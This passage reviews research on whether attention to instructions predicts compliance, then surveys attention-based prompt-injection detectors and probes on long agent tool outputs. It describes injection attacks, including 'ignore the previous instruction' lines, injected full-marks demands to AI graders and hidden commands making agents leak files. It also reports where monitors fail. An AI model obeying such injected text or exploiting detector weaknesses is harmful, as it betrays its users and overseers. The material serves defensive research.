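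Later work has largely confirmed the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research on several model architectures in which compliance fell as conversations got longer, but still presents attention decay as a hypothesis. *Drift No More?* (2025) disputes that drift must keep getting worse, and models it as a random process that settles around an equilibrium. If that is right, attention to the system prompt could keep falling as a conversation gets longer, even after compliance has levelled off.

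*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how a prompt's effect on a model's hidden states fades as more text follows it. Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written text, so any difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. In Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion, the difference after $t$ tokens of text was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $\alpha=0.6$, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long.

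This supports the idea that the prompt's influence weakens as the context grows, and adding a bias towards the prompt counteracted the loss. But Xiang found that attention weights were a misleading measure of the prompt's influence. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt matched the rate of forgetting only for a short period early in training. Before that, much of the prompt's influence came through later tokens. Afterwards, much of the attention weight went to attention sinks, which carried nothing specific to the prompt.

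Xiang held the text fixed, but in a real conversation the text can preserve an instruction. When the models wrote freely, the language of the prompt could still be detected from their output. A chatbot that has answered in French for ten rounds has ten French replies to imitate, so it may continue in French with very little attention to the system prompt. Once it has switched to English, its English replies make more English likely.

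Drift also isn't always steady. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a coding agent's odds of complying with a standing instruction were about 5.6 per cent lower with each additional function it wrote in a session, but the decline was uneven. After their first omission, agents still complied 55.0 per cent of the time. A slow fall in attention with length might match the average decline, but it could not identify the functions in which the agent failed to follow the instruction.

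### Better compliance without more attention

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) study world action models, which are robot controllers that predict future video along with the robot's movements. These models often ignore an instruction and repeat behavior from training. In the type they studied, language enters through cross-attention, where image positions supply the queries and the instruction's words supply the keys. The words therefore don't compete with image tokens for attention weight, whereas in a chat model an instruction does compete with data.

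The researchers measured attention to the words that distinguish an instruction from the alternatives in the same scene, such as "white" in "Grasp and lift the white shoe" when there is also a brown shoe. They averaged this attention over all 30 layers, 24 heads per layer and 80 image positions. They measured it in OpenWAM before and after training on scenes where only the instruction determines the right action. Testing 24 instructions across 12 scenes at both stages gave 48 observations, each paired with the success rate over 20 attempts.

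The rank correlation between attention and success was −0.010, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.250 to 0.212. Ji and colleagues warn that this does not establish independence, because the interval is wide enough to include a modest correlation in either direction. They also measured whether the object named in the instruction attended to those words more than the other objects did. This measure's correlation with success was also near zero, at −0.021.

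Pooling the two versions may have hidden a real link between attention and success. Training raised success on the full set of 16 grasping scenes from 11.1 to 47.8 per cent but did not detectably change attention to the distinguishing words. Pooling them therefore adds a large variation in success that attention cannot explain, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Averaging over every attention head could also have hidden a few informative ones. Even with a clear correlation, attention could have ranked instructions by difficulty but not identified which of the 20 attempts at one instruction would fail.

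Across other versions of OpenWAM, attention did not consistently rise or fall as other measures improved, so an operator could not have told from attention alone which version followed instructions better. A version trained for longer on more scenes paid about 21 per cent less attention to the distinguishing words than the original, although the target object was much easier to identify from its internal activations. A different training method raised success on another benchmark from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, and attention rose by about 17 per cent.

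The accuracy of the study's hidden-state probe at locating the target object had a correlation of 0.52 with success when the researchers pooled the two versions. Within the individual versions, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.33, and neither was statistically significant. The pooled correlation is higher partly because the trained version had both higher probe accuracy and higher success.

### More attention to a warning

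A comparison between prompts gave a similar result in automatic grading under attack. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) had language models mark student answers, some of which contained an injected instruction to award full marks. They tested three warnings against such instructions on Qwen3-4B and recorded the attention to each sentence, averaged over all layers and heads.

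| Warning | Attention to the warning | Attention to the injected text | Reduction in attention to the injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: treat what follows as data | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| After the answer: check for manipulation | 0.071 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| After the answer: final rule for grading | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

The final rule drew the most attention, but the warning placed before the answer suppressed the injected text most. Li, Filippov and colleagues attribute the warning's effect to its position and wording. Position plausibly matters because a causal mask allows only the earlier warning to change how the model represents the injected text.

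The percentages measure reductions in attention, not in successful attacks, so they do not show how often the grader stayed honest under each warning. This is a case study of three warnings in one small model, but it still gives an operator a reason not to choose a system prompt's wording by how much attention it attracts.

### Attending to a constraint and failing it

Suppose a user asks for exactly 50 words. Attention can bring the number 50 to every position in the reply, but the model must also count the words it has written and finish its last sentence on the 50th. Counting tokens isn't enough, because tokens are often fragments of words. A model that counts or plans its ending badly may write 47 words while attending to the "50" throughout. Its attention to the instruction would look normal, because the measurement only covers whether the model retrieved the number.

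The wording of an instruction also affects compliance. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave models logically related versions of instructions that require an exact count. One version phrased with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive phrasing, while another "avoid" version had little effect. In a test of nine models, moving the target later in a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Rewording also changes which tokens state the constraint and how many there are, so an attention threshold tuned on one phrasing may not work for another.

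Sometimes a model breaks one constraint by obeying another. Li, Yu and colleagues describe a prompt that told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use no commas and to repeat the entire request, which itself contained a comma, before writing a hotel advertisement. Without reasoning, the model left out the sentence with the comma and passed both checks, but with reasoning it included that sentence and failed the comma check. More attention to the request would hardly have helped, since the model could not follow both instructions literally.

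The scoring can also be wrong. In another of their examples, the model had to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the reasoning before it did, and the checker recorded a violation. Attention during the answer could not have predicted the recorded violation.

Too much attention to a constraint may also do harm. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added five constraints to the prompt. Each constraint described a feature of the model's own solution, such as its length or method, so the model had already met them all. With the constraints added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved only 91.4 per cent of these problems on average across mathematics, question answering and programming, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 65.4 per cent.

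The failed responses gave a larger share of their attention to the constraints than the successful ones did, the reverse of the pattern in *When Thinking Fails*. Failure is defined differently here, as a wrong solution to the main problem, whether or not the response met the added constraints. But a user who asks for a correct program under 40 lines wants both, and a monitor that flags only low attention to the line limit would miss a program that is short but wrong.

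## How well does attention reveal an injected instruction?

Attention-based detectors find injected instructions almost without error in short prompts. When an email or web page contains an injection, the model has two instructions to choose between, and they share a fixed total of attention. A shift of attention from one to the other should therefore be easier to detect than the small differences in attention between a reply that keeps to a word limit and one that overruns it. But on the long tool outputs that agents read, the best-known detector, Attention Tracker, can do little better than guessing.

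### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues compared the attention maps of Llama3-8B on ordinary prompts and on prompts with an injected instruction. In some heads, the injection shifted much of the last token's attention from the authorised instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect. In all the models they examined, the heads that showed this effect most strongly were mostly in the first few layers or the middle ones.

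Attention Tracker looks for these heads once per model, using a small synthetic dataset. The authorised instruction is "Say" followed by a random word, and 30 random sentences written by GPT-4 serve as harmless data. To make the attacks, the procedure adds a line to each sentence that tells the model to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. The model reads both versions, and the program records every head's instruction attention at the last token. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these readings, with $N$ for normal prompts and $A$ for attacks, the program keeps a head when

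$$(\mu_N-k\sigma_N)-(\mu_A+k\sigma_A)>0$$

The default is $k=4$, which is strict. Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on normal prompts (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.25 on attacks (standard deviation 0.04). The head passes because 0.60 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.48 is more than 0.25 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.41. A head that falls from 0.60 to 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups, fails because 0.48 is less than 0.52, even though its readings for the two groups would almost never overlap. In Llama3-8B, about 0.3 per cent of the 1,024 heads pass, or roughly three.

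For a new prompt, the detector averages instruction attention over the set $H$ of selected heads to get the focus score:

$$FS=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}A^{l,h}(I)$$

If the focus score is below a threshold, the detector rejects the prompt. The check needs no second run of the model.

The formula sums the attention on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the released code instead uses the instruction's share of the total attention on the instruction and data. They also found that the code added a second start token before the prompt, so for some models it measured attention one position away from the actual instruction and data. In their own tests, they corrected the position error and kept the share.

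### Near-perfect scores on short prompts

Hung and colleagues tested the detector on two public datasets, using five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. From Open-Prompt-Injection, they used 2,000 prompts that combine five tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with four styles of attack. The other dataset, from the company deepset, has 116 test prompts.

| Model | AUROC, Open-Prompt-Injection | AUROC, deepset |
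|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two classifiers that use only the text were less consistent. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second, and Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90.

Much of this success depends on choosing the right heads. Averaging over every head in Llama3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.821 on deepset, compared with 0.986 for the few heads selected at $k=4$. Raising $k$ to 5 left only about one head, and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

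The synthetic attacks are always longer than the harmless sentences, so the selected heads might only be responding to length. Hung and colleagues tested this by giving Llama3-8B increasingly long harmless data with the same instruction. The focus score fell only slightly, so length is an unlikely explanation, at least for short prompts.

The deepset results raise a different doubt. That dataset has no authorised instructions, so the researchers put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every prompt. They also tried 13 other texts with a small Qwen2 model, and the AUROC stayed between 0.893 and 0.972. With the meaningless string "asfdsasd" as the instruction, it was 0.967, higher than with "Tell me a joke" (0.919). The researchers present this as evidence of robustness, which it is for finding injections, but no model can follow "asfdsasd", so attention to it cannot be a sign of obedience. The detector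 seems to react to the injected text drawing attention away from whatever text is used as the instruction.

Qin and colleagues confirmed the high scores on newer and larger models. In their tests on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 1.000 on each of six models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B. Their own injection detector, a classifier that learns a weight for each head's instruction share, had the same scores. On Qwen3-8B, they also trained this classifier on one of six attack styles and tested it on another, and every combination gave an AUROC of 1.000. When the prompt is short and simple, neither the size of the model nor the wording of these standard attacks seems to make detection much harder.

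### Agents and long tool outputs

An agent often reads an injection inside a bank record or a chat history that its tools have returned. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker in this setting with the same five models. They used three collections of attacks on agents:

- AgentDojo places injections in the data of simulated environments, where an agent needs several steps to finish a task. The researchers used its banking and Slack tasks.
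- InjecAgent covers agents that use a wide range of tools.
- LLMail-Inject consists of attacks that people submitted to a public competition against an email assistant.

In AgentDojo, attention was measured at the step where the agent processes the tool result containing the injection, with the user's task treated as the instruction and the tool result as the data.

With heads chosen on the synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset, 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, 0.72 on InjecAgent and 0.57 on AgentDojo. Results on AgentDojo ranged from 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B. A value below 0.5 means attacks tended to have higher focus scores than harmless prompts, the opposite of what the detector assumes.

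For Llama-3-8B, the researchers plotted the focus score against prompt length. In the deepset data, harmless prompts scored clearly higher than attacks. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer, and the scores of harmless prompts and attacks largely overlapped.

Such an overlap can occur because instruction attention falls with length. Suppose again that a head gives every instruction-like token, now including injected ones, 7.39 times the weight of an ordinary token. The authorised instruction has 20 tokens, and an attacker injects another 20.

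| Ordinary data tokens | Instruction share without the injection | Instruction share with it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.425 | 0.298 |
| 1,500 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| 2,500 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

The injection lowers the share by 0.127 with 200 tokens of data, but by only 0.005 with 2,000 tokens. Ordinary variation in length between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens moves the share more, by 0.034. This effect of length is probably also why the detector's best threshold changes with context length, as *AttnTrace* (2025) notes.

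Detection is difficult for reasons besides length. Gupta and Tembey put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls into the same simple template, with a task followed by external content such as a support ticket. Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.707 on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, although these averages include more failed attacks than successful ones. The best of the five detectors on each model was a hidden-state probe, scoring 0.836 on the Qwen model and 0.935 on the Gemma model. Many of the injections sat inside plausible business text, and the researchers had rewritten some of them to make them more effective. Tests on synthetic sentences with one crude line at the end are probably a poor guide to performance on such material.

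Kawasaki and Lee's figures also have weaknesses. Their InjecAgent data contains 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases, so a few unusual harmless prompts could change the AUROC considerably. LLMail-Inject has no harmless emails, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini make some by deleting the injected text from each attack. The harmless versions are therefore shorter, which may have made them easier for the detector to distinguish from the attacks. The AgentDojo sample has only 51 prompts in total.

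### A learned weight for every head

Attention Tracker treats all its selected heads as equally informative and ignores the rest. Kawasaki and Lee propose an alternative, AttnDA, which keeps every head and learns its weight from labelled examples. It uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two groups. If $v$ is the variance of a head's instruction share within a group, the head's weight is roughly

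$$w=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_N}{v_A+v_N}$$

The full formula also includes a small constant that keeps the weights stable. To score a prompt, AttnDA multiplies each head's instruction share by that head's weight and adds up the results. A higher total makes the prompt more suspicious.

For example, suppose one head's share falls from 0.60 to 0.50 under attack, with a variance of 0.002 in each group. Its weight is −0.10/0.004 = −25. Another head's share rises from 0.20 to 0.26, with a variance of 0.001 in each group, so its weight is 0.06/0.002 = 30. A typical harmless prompt then scores −25 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.20 = −9.0, and a typical attack scores −25 × 0.50 + 30 × 0.26 = −4.7. Attention Tracker would discard both heads, the first because its share falls too little compared with the spread and the second because its share rises.

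The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models. "Own data" means the researchers chose the heads or learned the weights on a separate part of the dataset they tested on.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, own data | AttnDA, synthetic sentences | AttnDA, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
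| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker recovers almost completely on InjecAgent when its heads are selected using InjecAgent data. The distraction effect occurs there, but in different heads from those found using synthetic sentences. On AgentDojo, selecting new heads hardly helps Attention Tracker, while AttnDA reaches 0.94.

The learned weights may explain why. For Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo, 41.7 per cent of heads had positive weights, so their instruction share rose under attack. Heads with positive weights held 27.1 per cent of the total squared weight, compared with 1.3 per cent on deepset and none on LLMail-Inject. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of them. The exact percentage is uncertain because about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign across resamples of the small training set.

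The small sample also limits confidence in the 0.94. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and that includes uncertainty from the test prompts but not from the small number of training prompts. Even the low end is well above Attention Tracker's 0.62, so the improvement within AgentDojo is probably real. But it depends on having AgentDojo examples to learn from. With weights learned on any of the other three datasets, AttnDA scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo.

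### Separating conflicting from harmless instructions

A tool result can contain an instruction without being an attack. If a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, the checker may return "use active voice for clarity", which helps with the task. A detector that responds to any instruction in the data will raise a false alarm on this result.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, therefore trained a detector to sort inputs into three groups: those with an instruction that conflicts with the authorised one, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with neither. In one of their examples, a system prompt tells a coding assistant to avoid infinite loops. A user's request for a function supports that instruction if it adds that the function must not contain endless loops, and conflicts with it if it adds that infinite loops are fine, although the two requests use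 much the same words.

AlignSentinel records how much each token of the untrusted input attends to each token of the authorised instruction, in every layer and head, rather than reading attention only at the end of the prompt. For a tool result of 100 tokens and a user request of 20, this gives 2,000 token pairs, and in Llama-3.1-8B each pair has 1,024 attention weights. The detector needs an input of fixed size, so AlignSentinel has to combine the pairs. The simpler version, Avg-first, averages over all the pairs and passes the 1,024 averages to a small neural network. Enc-first runs each pair through part of the network before averaging, which can preserve differences that a plain average loses. For example, two pairs with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in some head have the same mean as two pairs with 0.5 and 0.5, but a network that processes each pair separately can distinguish them.

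The researchers had GPT-4o write a benchmark with 80 imaginary agents in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. In each field, they trained on eight agents and tested on the other two. On Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both versions missed at most 5 per cent of conflicting instructions on average and raised false alarms on at most 3 per cent of the other inputs.

Attention Tracker did much worse on the same benchmark with Qwen3-8B. It missed between 1 and 49 per cent of conflicting instructions in tool results, depending on the field, and between 49 and 95 per cent of those in user messages. It raised almost no false alarms on user messages, so a different threshold would have caught more of the conflicting instructions, but it is unknown how many more false alarms that would have caused. User messages are also harder for it to classify, because all three kinds contain a request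 and differ only in how that request relates to the system prompt.

Some of AlignSentinel's success may come from the benchmark. Jia and colleagues also used the same examples to train a text classifier that read only the untrusted input, not the authorised instruction. On tool results, it missed at most 17 per cent of conflicting instructions in any field and raised false alarms on at most 3 per cent of the other inputs, so these generated attacks were evidently recognisable from their wording alone. On user messages, it missed up to 72 per cent and raised false alarms on up to 25 per cent. Attention has its clearest advantage on user messages, where detecting a conflict depends on what is in the system prompt.

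The results were good but further from perfect on data from other sources. IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, includes system prompts with a single rule, such as "no commas". On these, Enc-first missed 4 to 10 per cent of conflicts and Avg-first missed 10 to 16 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B on Open-Prompt-Injection, Avg-first raised false alarms on 15 per cent of harmless prompts and Enc-first on 6 per cent. Neither benchmark contains long agent sessions like those in AgentDojo, where Attention Tracker performed worst.

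### Measuring attention to the injected text

A detector can look for the text that attention has moved to, rather than checking whether attention has left the authorised instruction. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe such a detector, Rennervate, in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. For each token of the external data, Rennervate collects the attention that token receives from the first 32 tokens of the reply, in all layers and heads. A small network then classifies the token as part of an injection or not.

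Only some heads and some reply tokens are informative, so Rennervate learns a weight for each, a technique called attentive pooling. Suppose three heads give a token attention weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50. Their plain average is 0.18. If the network has learned to weight the heads by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 0.404, which is much closer to the informative head's 0.50. Rennervate pools over the reply tokens first and then over the heads, and in both steps it also computes a weighted standard deviation. It then smooths its predictions over neighbouring tokens and reports an injection if more than five tokens in a row are flagged. It can also delete those tokens and let the model continue with the rest.

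The researchers built a dataset of 100,000 injected and 10,000 harmless examples. Most injections ask a simple unrelated question, such as the name of the first month of the year, so a program can check whether the model answered it. On 10,000 test examples, half of them injected, Rennervate's accuracy ranged from 97.88 per cent on Dolly-7B to 99.58 per cent on Falcon-7B. On LLaMA3-8B it reached 99.37 per cent, compared with 83.23 per cent for Attention Tracker and 95.07 per cent for TaskTracker, which reads hidden states. In another test with 1,000 injections, deleting the flagged tokens cut the share of successful attacks on LLaMA3-8B from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent.

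On five combinations of tasks from other datasets, Rennervate's accuracy ranged from 80.20 to 100 per cent across the five models. It was lowest with LLaMA3-8B, on prompts that asked the model to compare two sentences and contained an injected request for sentiment analysis. Rennervate missed 35.3 per cent of those injections.

The detector works only after the model has started its reply. On Dolly-7B, its accuracy was 80.85 per cent with only the first reply token and 92.96 per cent with the first two. It is also less directly related to instruction attention than the focus score is, because it can locate an injection without measuring how much attention the authorised instruction still gets.

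### What carries over to a new setting

Kawasaki and Lee compared the head weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B on different datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The AgentDojo weights had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets and the synthetic sentences. Two resampled versions of the AgentDojo training data gave weights with a similarity of 0.80, so noise from the small sample does not explain the mismatch. The other sets of weights were moderately similar to one another, at 0.26 to 0.65. At least in this model, no fixed group of heads responds to injections in the same way across all the datasets.

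The direction of the change isn't fixed either. Qin and colleagues also distinguish "distracted" heads, which shift attention towards the data when an injection is present, from "anchoring" heads, which shift it towards the instruction. In Qwen3-8B, their injection classifier used about ten heads per task, and most were distracted heads. This fits the other results on short prompts, where nearly all the useful heads attend less to the instruction. Neither study establishes why so many heads attend more to it in AgentDojo.

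Detectors with more freedom to fit their training data can do worse on other data. When Kawasaki and Lee let AttnDA account for correlations between heads, its AUROC for Qwen2-1.5B on AgentDojo rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but the same weights scored 0.41 on InjecAgent instead of 0.84. Rennervate involves a similar trade-off. On Dolly-7B, a version with a single pooling step was more accurate on the researchers' own dataset (99.53 against 97.88 per cent) but less accurate on four of the five outside combinations, including one where accuracy fell from 93.85 to 81.20 per cent.

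Attention still transferred better than the hidden-state classifier in Kawasaki and Lee's comparison. That classifier used the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt. It scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but averaged only 0.58 on the others. AttnDA averaged 0.79 in the same transfer tests, and Attention Tracker averaged 0.75. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which a classifier can mistake for signs of an attack. However, they tested only one simple classifier at one layer, and the hidden-state probes that did best in Gupta and Tembey's tests were built differently.

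A signal does seem to exist in general. In each of the four datasets, a weighted sum of the heads' instruction shares separated attacks from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of at least 0.89 when the weights were learned from similar data. An operator who wants to protect an agent therefore needs labelled examples of that agent's own tool outputs. Examples from other agents are not an obvious substitute, because on each of the three agent datasets, weights learned on the short deepset prompts did at least as well as weights learned on either of the other two agent datasets (0.86 against 0.82 on InjecAgent, for instance).

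## Can attention tell an override from an attempt that failed?

Tests of injection detectors mostly count every injected prompt as a positive case, even when the model ignored the injection and did its original task. To know whether a model is still following its instructions, an operator needs a signal that distinguishes overrides from failed attacks. Two studies from 2026 sorted attacks by outcome, and in both, attention was informative about the outcome. In the more direct study, a classifier trained on past outcomes ranked overrides above failed attacks about 95 per cent of the time, though part of that score probably reflects differences between prompt templates.

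### Five signals, sorted by outcome

Gupta and Tembey compared five signals on the same prompts:

- Attention Tracker, computed here as the share of attention that its selected heads give to the authorised instruction rather than to the external content.
- PIShield, a hidden-state probe that Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PIShield*. It uses the model's vector at the last token to separate clean text from text with an injected instruction.
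- The J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's internal vectors into words the model may be about to use. The score depends on how prominent attack-related words such as "fake" and "injection" are.
- An exposure probe based on the work of Dong and colleagues, which estimates from the hidden state whether the model has just read an injection.
- A role probe adapted from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which estimates how closely the model's representation of the external content resembles that of a system message.

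None of the five was trained on outcomes. GPT-5.6-luna sorted the attacks by comparing each reply with the injected demand in two separate passes, and a further judgement settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Of the 2,000 attacks on each model, 800 overrode Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 overrode Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Gupta and Tembey compared each group of attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts, and the table gives the AUROC of each signal for each comparison.

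| Signal | Qwen, overrides | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, overrides | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at picking out overrides on both models, and PIShield was the best at picking out failed attacks. Attention Tracker's mediocre overall score of 0.794 on the Qwen model is the average of 0.949 on overrides and 0.691 on failed attacks, weighted by group size (40% and 60%). Most of its weakness was therefore on attacks that the model resisted.

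The underlying attention readings differ just as clearly. On Qwen, the instruction received an average of 52.5 per cent of the selected heads' attention in failed attacks and 19.2 per cent in overrides. On Gemma, the shares were 47.8 and 22.9 per cent.

### From harmless prompts to a direct comparison

Both AUROCs compare attacks with harmless prompts, so neither measures how well the detector separates overrides from failed attacks. Suppose a detector gives every harmless prompt a score of 0.3 and every override 0.5, while half of the failed attacks score 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The AUROC against harmless prompts is then 1.0 for overrides and 0.5 for failed attacks, a bigger gap than any in the table. But an override outscores a failed attack only half the time, so ranking by score separates the two no better than chance.

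The average shares make such an extreme case unlikely for Attention Tracker, because they compare the two groups directly. But without the spread around those averages, we can't tell how often the detector would rank an override above a failed attack.

Gupta and Tembey also selected some attacks by outcome. When an attack failed, they added a directive that presents the injected demand as authoritative, and they used the new version only if it worked. This produced 53 of the 800 overrides on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. A detector that responded only to the added directive would therefore appear to recognise overrides.

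The AUROC for a group is an average over its attacks, so we can calculate how much the added directive could matter. Even if all 234 strengthened attacks on Gemma outscored every harmless prompt, the other 335 overrides would still need an AUROC of 0.81 to bring the group's AUROC to 0.887. The corresponding figure for Qwen is 0.945. Both are far above the scores for failed attacks, so the added directive cannot explain most of the gap.

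### Recognising an attack and obeying it

PIShield's reversed order makes sense given how it was trained. Zou and colleagues started from the observation that an injection is itself an instruction, and trained PIShield on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted. In their own tests, it falsely flagged 0.5 per cent of clean texts and missed 1.4 per cent of injected ones. Their version reads only the external data, not the authorised instruction, so it has no information about whether the model will follow the authorised instruction or the injected one.

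Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy to detect and easy for the model to reject. A subtler one may be harder to recognise but more effective. In one of their overrides, a support ticket about travel claims contained an internal note asking for administrator addresses instead of a summary, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplied some likely ones. PIShield and Attention Tracker both read the model at the end of the prompt, so the timing of the reading does not explain the difference between the two detectors.

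A model may recognise an attack and still obey it, as Qwen3-8B often did. Dong and colleagues found strong signs of exposure in all eight models they tested, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Their probes had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the probes' training data. Probes also reached 0.964 and 0.945 on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. So the internal sign of an injection can be present before a model has learned how to respond to one.

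The models' written reasoning was a better guide to the outcome. When it was effectively defensive, the attack failed 92.9 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues then inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected exposure. On a set of difficult agent tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent. Inserting the warning at every turn cut it to 3.6 per cent. The protection therefore came mainly from the warning, while the probe limited how often it was inserted. This suggests the model already had the information it needed to resist but often failed to use it.

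Outcomes were also harder to predict than exposure. Gupta and Tembey cite a comparison on Qwen3-8B in which exposure probes had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained to predict the attack's success had 0.825 to 0.891. Chance may account for some of this difference. Dong and colleagues let their agents choose words partly at random, so the same prompt could produce an override on one run but not on another. Suppose half of the attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. A detector given the exact probabilities would have an AUROC of only 0.90 for predicting the outcomes of single runs. The same limit applies to any attention reading taken before the reply.

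### Text taken for someone else's words

An attention monitor relies on the operator's record of which tokens are instructions and which are data, but the model's representation may not match that record. To test this, Ye and colleagues placed the same passages of neutral web text inside the markers for each role, such as user, assistant or tool, and trained a linear probe to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Since the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

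They then took real messages from chatbot users and marked them as tool output. Across four models, from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user. The style of the text therefore affected the models' representations more than the marker did.

Overrides were more common when this confusion was stronger. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a hidden command telling an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to leak a file. The command was always the same, but they used 212 versions of the surrounding text, some of which attributed the command to the user. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the model's representation of the command was least user-like and 70 per cent of the time when it was most user-like.

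This comparison is more direct than the one with harmless prompts, because every trial contained an attack with the same command. The text around the command varied, and some versions may have been more persuasive for other reasons. But in a regression that controlled for the role the text claimed, each 0.1 rise in the user probability still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

Attention determines how much of the injected text reaches the reply, while the model's representation of that text's role may affect whether it treats the text as a command or as information. A model has to attend to an email to summarise it, so high attention to the data does not by itself show that something is wrong. Gupta and Tembey measured both attention and role representation on the same prompts but did not report whether combining them predicts overrides better than attention alone.

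### A probe trained on outcomes

Qin and colleagues compared overrides with failed attacks directly. Their system, BASIS, feeds every head's instruction share $\rho_{l,h}$ to two linear classifiers. The presence probe is the injection detector that had an AUROC of 1.000 on short prompts. The override probe learns only from attacks and separates those the model obeyed from those it resisted. Both have the form

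$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_{l,h}w_{l,h}\,\rho_{l,h}+b\Big)$$

where the weights $w_{l,h}$ and the constant $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The training penalises large weights, so most of them end up at exactly zero.

Each attack told the model to output one of about 100 fixed phrases, such as "purple elephant dancing", so a program could label each outcome by checking the reply for the phrase. The tests covered six models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, on four tasks.

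The presence probe's score was a poor guide to which attacks worked, with an AUROC of 0.707. The override probe averaged 0.953, with task averages ranging from 0.919 on translation to 0.982 on sentiment classification. Its best and worst single results both came from Qwen3-32B, with 0.995 on sentiment and 0.851 on translation, so performance on one task is weak evidence of performance on another, even for the same model. The override probe also needed little data, reaching an AUROC of about 0.97 on sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B from 100 labelled attacks.

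The two probes used largely different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe needed only about ten heads per task, while the override probe typically kept 100 to 300, about half with positive weights and half with negative. On the summarisation task with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the presence probe kept seven heads, mostly in early layers, while the override probe kept 149, mainly in middle and late layers. This fits the patching results of Wen and colleagues, who found that the outcome of an attack on Qwen3-4B depended on the later layers.

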